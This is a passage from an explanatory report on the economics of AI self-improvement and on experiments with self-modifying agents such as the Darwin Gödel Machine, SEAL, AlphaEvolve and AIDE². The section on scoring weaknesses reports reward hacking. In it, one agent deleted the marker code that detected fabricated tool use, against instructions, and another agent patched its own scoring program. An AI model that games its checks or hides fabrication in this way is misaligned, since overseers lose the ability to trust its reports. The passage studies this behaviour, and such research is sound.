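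As Kendiukhov pointed out, we can't tell from the steady trend under human researchers alone whether an explosion would follow, but comparing that trend with the growth in research behind it gives r. This method assumes that r stays the same when AI takes over the research.

### How Davidson arrives at 1.2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought compares the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort. The best data came from Epoch AI's work on computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image). Training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. But vision researchers also had more computing power every year, whereas an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would not. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore adjusts the figure in several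 steps.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The largest upward adjustment is for capability. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a company can make the same model for half the cost or a better model for the same cost. Davidson estimates that the better model is worth about as much as having four times as many copies of the old one. This estimate relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

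The largest downward adjustment is for hardware scale. Some algorithms only become useful on larger computers, so each increase in computer size may have made some new discoveries easy. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in vision doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which excludes most of these discoveries, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson multiplies the estimate of 3 by the ratio of these doubling times, 9/16, to get 1.7.

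Davidson's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. Several of the steps behind this range are guesses. If we leave out the adjustment for capability and keep the others in proportion, the central estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

Values within the range also imply very different futures. Suppose m is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month.

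| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% longer | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | 3.7 months |

With an r of 0.8, which fails the economists' test, software still improves a thousandfold in under a year and a half. Over a few years, the initial speed of automated research can matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every time in the last column would be twelve times as long.

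These figures ignore the time needed to train each new model. Davidson replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If its software became four times as efficient, it could train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time. Progress could still accelerate, but more slowly than in the table, because only part of each gain would go into better models. Ord's doubts about shortening the loop indefinitely apply here too.

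### How fast software is improving

Any estimate of r depends on how fast software has been improving, which is hard to measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. If research input doubles every year, r is about 2.6, and if it quadruples, r is about 1.3. If research input quadruples but efficiency actually rises only threefold a year, r is about 0.8.

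In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence for rapid software progress. He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates would have credited larger training runs with some gains that came from better methods.

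This suggests that software has improved faster than outsiders thought, but it does not show that r is higher. Anthropic had more researchers, more chips for experiments and more help from AI than in earlier years, so the faster progress may have come from more research. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to expect slower progress on fixed hardware. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the others, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind modern language models.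 The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. A software-only explosion would keep the gains already made, because it would start with today's large computers, but it would miss any that depend on even larger ones.

### What happens when computation runs short

Davidson lowers his estimate from 4 to 3, a fairly small adjustment, to account for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. Under the computation bottleneck objection, the adjustment should be much larger, because a million AI researchers sharing the same computers might get little more done than a thousand.

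The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula for research output F, with computation C and labour L given equal weight:

F = (½C^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so raising labour from 1 to 100 while computation stays at 1 raises output from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 2/(1/C + 1/L), and the same increase in labour raises output only to 1.98. More labour can then never raise output past 2, because 1/C stays at 1 however small 1/L becomes.

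| σ | Output with labour at 10 | At 100 | At 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If the inputs are complements, an explosion that relies on labour alone eventually stops, but the limit may be high. With σ at 0.8, enough AI labour could still make research sixteen times as productive.

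Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ changes the test for explosive growth:

- If σ is above 1, the test is still whether r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. With equal weights, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

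Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

There are reasonable arguments both that computation and researchers' thinking are substitutes and that they are complements. Better researchers can replace computation with thought by designing experiments more carefully, choosing the most informative ones and running them on smaller models. But a company eventually has to test whether an idea works in a large model, and thought can't entirely replace that test.

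### Two opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computation for its research. When computation gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with computation should buy much more computation per employee. The elasticity σ is the percentage increase in computation per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation.

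They fitted two versions of this model. The first, in which researchers combine labour with raw computation, gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computation are strong substitutes. The second, in which researchers combine labour with experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

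The versions disagree because a unit of computation became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became much more expensive. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold while frontier models need a thousand times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. During these years, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. In the first version, they were buying more computation as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second, they kept paying for frontier experiments even though the price of these rose faster than wages, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

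Neither estimate is very reliable. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers, and some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research computation. They assumed it was a third of training computation for every company in every year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024.

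That assumption weakens the second version more. The number of frontier experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research computation to its training computation, which the assumption fixes at one-third. The data therefore contain no variation in the quantity whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure. The model also fits 98% of the variation in computation per employee, partly because it uses training computation to explain research computation, which they had calculated from training computation. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

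The first version has better data but a less plausible account of research. If only raw computation mattered, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely. The second version probably describes AI research better, at least for ideas that take a lot of computation to test. It may still overstate the bottleneck, because it assumes that AI systems doing research would be no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If they were better, they would get more useful evidence from each unit of research computation, and the bottleneck would ease as AI improved.

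### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A software-only explosion keeps the stock of chips fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps research in the others, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

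Chips could matter a great deal. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity over the same period implies that research effort doubled a little over four times. By this simplified calculation, r for chip research is about 5, much higher than most estimates for software.

Suppose that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to both software efficiency and chip performance, and that σ is 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. To test whether growth is explosive, we multiply each sector's r by the share of its research that AI has automated, and check whether the results add up to more than 1. If r is 0.8 for software and AI does all software research, software contributes 0.8, which is too little by itself. If r is 5 for chips and AI also does 5% of chip research,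 chips contribute 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05.

Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, gives a similar result. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the date at which its equations go to infinity, within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) describe a wider effect, in which abundant AI labour speeds up both other technologies and the production of ordinary goods.

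They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The formula for σ = 0.5 shows how this could work. Output can at most double if the slow input has a weight of one-half, but it can rise tenfold if the weight is one-tenth and a hundredfold if it is one-hundredth. Each task that AI takes over reduces this weight and so raises the ceiling on output. This is a good answer to people who treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it depends on how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, and that pace is an assumption in the model.

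The simulation is better evidence that modest automation outside software could strengthen the feedback a lot than it is for the six-year figure or any other particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises generation time, which is a particular problem for chips because a factory has to make each new design, and a major advance might need new machines or a new factory. Six years might allow only a few rounds of improvement.

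### The loop as a chain of effects

The Elasticity Institute economists divide the feedback into smaller parts and draw their models as diagrams. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and is labeled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect for each 1% change in the cause. Multiplying the elasticities along a path gives that path's strength, and adding the strengths of the paths shows whether acceleration would sustain itself.

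Suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI 1% more useful. People still do most of the research, so total research input rises by only 0.2%. If each 1% increase in research input raises the rate of discovery by 0.6%, the feedback is 1 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Acceleration sustains itself only if the feedback exceeds b. If b is 0.5, the feedback would need to be about four times as strong.

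The paper concludes that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Its parameters are very uncertain, and in a note for METR two of its authors describe their calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. A shortage of data, training computation or experiments could halt an acceleration after it began. An acceleration could also halt if AI improved at designing algorithms but not at the rest of research. The two authors don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

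The investment firm Paradigm based its web game, *RSI Simulator*, partly on the same paper. In the game, progress can accelerate for a while and then stall long before intelligence reaches any physical limit. Paradigm considers this likely if computation remains a bottleneck. It chose the game's settings for teaching, not prediction, so the game illustrates the models but is not separate evidence. It is still a reason not to treat r as a constant, since a loop that passes the test one year could fail it the next.

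### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), the best-known sceptical calculation from that year, uses the Elasticity Institute's model and concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, still expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other field.

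A calculation of this kind depends on how much improvements in AI raise the rate of discovery and how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Naam thinks that better AI raises the rate only a little, partly because of data from OpenAI, and that discoveries get harder quickly. In Naam's view, impressive figures for AI's contribution turn into much smaller gains in actual progress.

Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. In the equation at the start of this section, if m is 0.6 and b is 0.5, software that improves sixfold in a year needs about 4.5 times as much research the next year to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then supply much more research without speeding up progress.

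This is a strong argument against the claim that any self-improvement must lead to an explosion, but it is weaker as a forecast of what would happen once AI could do all the research. In the chain example, the feedback was only 0.12 because a 1% gain in AI raised total research by 0.2%. If AI did all the research, the same gain would raise total research by 1%, the feedback would be 0.6, and the loop would pass the test even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

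Naam's estimate is therefore compatible with Davidson's. If r is 1.2 and a 1% gain in AI raises total research by 0.08% to 0.17%, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak. The disagreement is mainly about whether that increase in research would become several times larger as AI took over the remaining work. It might not if computation or another scarce input still limited research.

Naam accepts that the estimate could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about its argument because it rests on many assumptions. He also questions how much the dispute matters in practice, since AI may become superhuman at most things within a few years even without an explosion.

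### Whether later measurements change the result

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate bears directly on how much AI speeds up AI development, the most uncertain step in the feedback loop.

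We can roughly estimate its effect on Naam's result from Lifland and colleagues' reading that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Suppose the effective compute behind Anthropic's models had grown tenfold while this help built up. The feedback is then log 1.7 divided by log 10, or 0.23. If b is 0.5, the loop would need to be about twice as strong to sustain itself. If effective compute had instead grown a hundredfold, the feedback would be about 0.12, and the loop would need to be about four times as strong.

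Both results are closer to the threshold than Naam's, but they depend on assumed values for b and for the growth in effective compute. METR's measurement makes a factor of 10 harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. It does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because progress also speeds up when a company adds staff and chips, and AI's help may have produced only a one-time increase in pace.

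The measurement itself also warrants caution. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate, though it also argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way. The redactions are the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot recalculate the feedback without the underlying figures.

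### From partial to full automation

Every estimate of r comes from a period in which people did most of the research. To apply these estimates to a company whose research AI has fully automated, economists have to extrapolate to conditions that differ from the past in several ways at once. For example, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed almost the same. In the historical data, both grew together, so their effects are difficult to separate.

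Adding AI researchers would also differ from adding people. A company that doubles its human staff usually has to hire less experienced researchers and spend more time coordinating them, whereas copies of an AI system would all have the skill of the best one, which would raise m. But copies might also have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so the value of each extra copy would fall faster, which would lower m. We cannot tell from data on human research teams which effect would be larger.

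An estimate of r that compares one company's progress with its own research may be too high. Companies read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so a company's software may improve because of research done elsewhere. An estimate for the whole field avoids this error, but it may not apply to a single company racing ahead in secret, which would not have the whole field's research to draw on.

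AI laboratories could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing more data. The two economists who wrote the METR note say that the laboratories released a lot of useful data on AI's contribution to research over six months, and their paper lists further figures they would like released. Such figures would show whether a given improvement in AI adds more to research as AI takes over more of the work, a question that Naam's and Davidson's estimates both leave open.

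## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Computer scientists can build small versions of the self-improvement loop and measure a program each time it changes, rather than inferring the loop's strength from historical data. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) inspired many of these experiments. It describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help.

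### Proof as the ideal

A Gödel machine starts with a program that does its task, possibly badly, and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, a utility function, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, allowing for the resources that computation uses.

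The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that carrying it out now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite. The proof therefore has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. From this, Schmidhuber derives a theorem that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial search method.

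This guarantee applies only to rewrites the machine can prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power may have to pass over some good rewrites. A real machine must also pass over any it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people often improve software without proofs, by making a change and checking whether the program works better.

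For a modern AI agent, proving that a self-modification will help is difficult for more practical reasons than Gödel's theorem. A proof that a coding agent would benefit from a tool that runs tests needs axioms about the jobs people will give the agent, and a theorem about how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. They replaced the proof with a trial, in which the system makes the change, runs the new agent on a benchmark and records the score. This makes self-modification practical, but a benchmark score is evidence only about tasks like those in the benchmark.

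### Rewriting the surrounding code

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes an agent's scaffolding and leaves the model's weights alone. It starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
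3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If it solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance is proportional to a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. A childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks gets about 0.05, so the system picks it about half as often.

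Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python software projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the loop removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
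| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative for forecasts because it separates recursion from ordinary search. When the starting agent made every modification, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Letting the improved agents make the modifications added another 11 points. Self-modification therefore accounts for a little over a third of the gain, and a fixed programmer trying many ideas could have produced the rest.

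There is also some direct evidence that the improved agents were better at modifying code. In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the modifications. The figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves. In that version, a bad rewrite damages the agent that has to make the next one. The archive lets the system return to an earlier agent or build on a weak one, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their parents.

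The improvements were ones a good engineer might make. The agents learned to replace a specific passage instead of overwriting a whole file, to attempt a task several times, and to use a model to choose the best attempt.

Some of these improvements transferred well to other models and to another benchmark. The system had developed its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced that model, the starting scaffolding scored 19.0% and the evolved scaffolding scored 59.5%. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% on the full benchmark.

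Transfer was much weaker in other cases. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. On Polyglot, the system had developed its scaffolding with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the scaffolding added only a little over one point when moved to either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues describe this as generalising across models, which seems generous. With o3-mini, 80 rounds of self-modification had raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified starting agent raised it slightly more, to 32.0%.

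The underlying models, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite the rule or train a new model, but either would take far more computation, and the SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

### Changing the weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own further training (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). In one experiment, the model had to learn facts from a short passage well enough to answer questions about them without seeing the passage again.

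SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. The system trains a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then tests the copy with questions about the passage. In the outer loop, the system compares several sets of notes for each passage and trains the original model to write notes like those that produced the copy that answered best. The outer loop therefore improves the model's ability to write its own training data, which is a narrow form of getting better at self-improvement.

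The model had about 7 billion weights. The table gives its accuracy after training on one passage at a time and after training on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
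| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After the outer loop, the small model's notes were slightly more useful to it than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. About half of the improvement over training on the passage alone came from having notes at all. Learning to write better notes added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 points for 200 passages together.

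In a second experiment, a model with about a billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It could generate rotated or reflected copies of the examples and set the length and speed of training. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. These figures come from only eight test puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because the model could solve them with suitable training. A training recipe designed by people solved all eight.

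SEAL's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of the outer loop, but later rounds added less and less. A more serious problem was catastrophic forgetting. When the system trained the model on one passage after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages, because each update changes the weights that store what it learned before. A program that edits its scaffolding can back up every file and combine the best parts, but sets of weights are harder to combine, so each round of retraining may undo part of an earlier one.

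Much of the process was also outside the model's control. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but in SEAL it can only specify training data and a few settings, which a fixed training procedure then applies. Each passage also has to come with questions and answers. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and evaluate a separate copy of the model. One round of 50 passages with five sets of notes each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

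### Speeding up the training process

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved part of the process that trains the Gemini models it uses. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe how it works in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and prompts Gemini to change it, including other successful attempts in the prompt. It then runs the new version, scores it and adds it to the database.

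One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small program that runs on AI chips) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides each large multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. Google's engineers collected a set of matrix shapes. AlphaEvolve used half of them to search for a better rule for choosing the block size, and the engineers tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

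The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time, a share that can be calculated from them. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore cut the total by only about 5%. This is a small-scale example of Thorstad's bottleneck objection. Halving Gemini's training time through 1% savings would take 69 of them, each in a part of the process that still had room for improvement.

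AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and the new rule wastes less capacity this way. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported it. In another test, AlphaEvolve made a kernel that runs trained models 32% faster.

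These savings are useful, and they come from a system that people had already worked hard to optimise, but they are weak evidence of recursion. Faster training makes Gemini cheaper, and Google could spend the savings on a better model, but the savings do not themselves make Gemini better at finding further savings. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), AlphaEvolve improves the program it is working on while its own search procedure stays fixed. The main exception is that it can revise some of the instructions in its prompts.

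The larger saving may be in people's time. Novikov and colleagues report that automated experiments did in days what had taken engineers several months. People still had to choose the goal and write the scoring function, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

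By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1% saving for Gemini, but such gains depend heavily on how well engineers had tuned the original code, and Klarna's may have had more room for improvement than Google's.

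### The strongest successor of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a very basic agent, so its gains might have been easy to achieve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. It compares the results of AIDE², a 2026 system from the company Weco AI, with those of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

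An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a small model or improving an algorithm, within a fixed budget in dollars. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and results, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if the new inner agent gets a higher grade on data that it could not see while working. The fixed budget prevents an agent from raising its grade just by spending more.

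Over an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the engineers' agent's score of 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent tries several strategies in parallel and gives the model short summaries instead of the full history of its attempts. On two of the later test benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which leaves more of a fixed budget for new attempts.

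The improvements transferred well to four benchmarks that were not used in the run, with the final agent equalling or beating the engineers' agent on each. One benchmark involved speeding up or improving the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that was absent from the run. This is better evidence of transfer than the results for harnesses (scaffolding) that *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) summarises, in which improvements carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. However, an agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

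Srikanth and colleagues call this process recursive self-improvement, but during the eight-day run the engineers' outer agent did all the rewriting. The inner agent improved but never took over that job. The run therefore resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run in which the starting agent made every modification. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, uses a stricter definition, under which a change must also affect the process that makes the next change. It finds that few of the systems it reviews meet this definition.

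Other recent systems come closer to the strict definition. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its gains extend across several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the system picks parent agents. It favours those whose descendants do well over those that do well themselves, which is closer to what recursion requires.

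Agents can also train other models from start to finish on a small scale. In MLE-Bench, one of the four benchmarks that Srikanth and colleagues used, an agent does all the engineering for a series of data-science competitions. The models it trains are specialised, and none could do the agent's job. For language models, Srikanth and colleagues list 2026 systems that each automate one part of development, such as generating training data, selecting it or improving the first stage of training. *ParetoRSI-Gym* tests how well agents can select data for the later stages. Designing a successor would require automating the whole process, which none of these systems does.

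### Whether the gains grow

Srikanth and colleagues used what they call an ignition test to check directly whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements. They took the best inner agent from the first 50 steps of their run and gave it the outer agent's job. They compared it with the engineers' agent in the same job, running each three times for 50 steps from the same starting point.

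The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, which could mean it made improvements faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more runs would have cost too much.

Results were more positive for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where letting improved agents do the modifying raised the final SWE-bench score from 39% to 50%. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues compared their improved agents with one that had only two crude tools, whereas the ignition test used an agent with two years of engineering behind it. Better scaffolding may make an agent much better at self-modification at first but hardly any better later.

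The timing of AIDE²'s improvements is consistent with this. The system accepted five rewrites in the first half of the run and two in the second. Seven rewrites are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of acceleration. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving over its 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved it further.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. A new editing tool can enlarge the set for a while. SEAL's model could only write notes or choose among a few training settings, so its set was fixed from the start, and its gains levelled off soonest.

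By this criterion, levelling off in these experiments is weak evidence about what would happen at a company that can change everything at once. AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one, and neither model changed during the run. An AI company could also replace the models, which might allow changes that no scaffolding could achieve. Each round would also take much longer and cost much more.

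### Why the scoring test is the weak point

A system that accepts any change that raises its score will also accept changes that don't improve its ability. The simplest cause is chance. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 50 tasks, with a 30% chance of solving each one. The highest scorer will typically solve about 46% of them, even though all the agents are equally good. A system that tests many variants and reports the best score can therefore appear to improve when its ability hasn't changed.

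The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results appear to show this effect. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the full benchmark. The best agent still improved on the full benchmark, but its gain there was about a third smaller.

Chance errors can also build up. If AIDE² accepts a worse agent because it scored well by chance, every later rewrite starts from that agent. An archive reduces the damage because the system can return to an earlier agent.

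Systems that rewrite themselves can also raise their test scores without fixing the problem being tested. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in which the model made up results for tools it had never run. To detect this, they had the software insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating tool use. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers. The model could still invent results, but it had no markers to copy, so the test no longer detected them. Zhang and colleagues had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detection code. The best agent that addressed the actual problem scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the agent that deleted the marker code.

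Researchers call this reward hacking. People caught it easily here because they read the winning agent's code, which would be much harder after thousands of rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues already find their evolved agents difficult to interpret and can't tell which parts matter. One accepted mechanism, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, didn't change any choices when they checked it.

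Hiding the test data from the agent helps. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a separate set of tasks, in which agents wrote faster kernels. They counted an agent as hacking if a kernel's measured speedup did not carry over when they used the kernel to train a real model. The final agent hacked in 12 of 38 cases (32%), down from 21 (55%) for the starting agent but only three fewer than the engineers' agent (39%).

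Even so, the final AIDE² agent changed how its own work was scored. A fault in one task's scoring program made every test fail if a single one did, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch may have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and an agent that can repair a scoring program might also be able to corrupt one. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of improvement than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

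AlphaEvolve largely avoids these problems on the Gemini kernel because its score is almost the same as its goal. Google wants the kernel to run faster, the system times it on real chips, and changing the block size cannot alter the mathematical operation. No comparable measurement exists for skill at AI research. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself, and they call this a key assumption. The ignition test measured this directly instead of assuming it, but six runs of 50 steps each were too few to give an answer.

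## Tests of competence across many tasks

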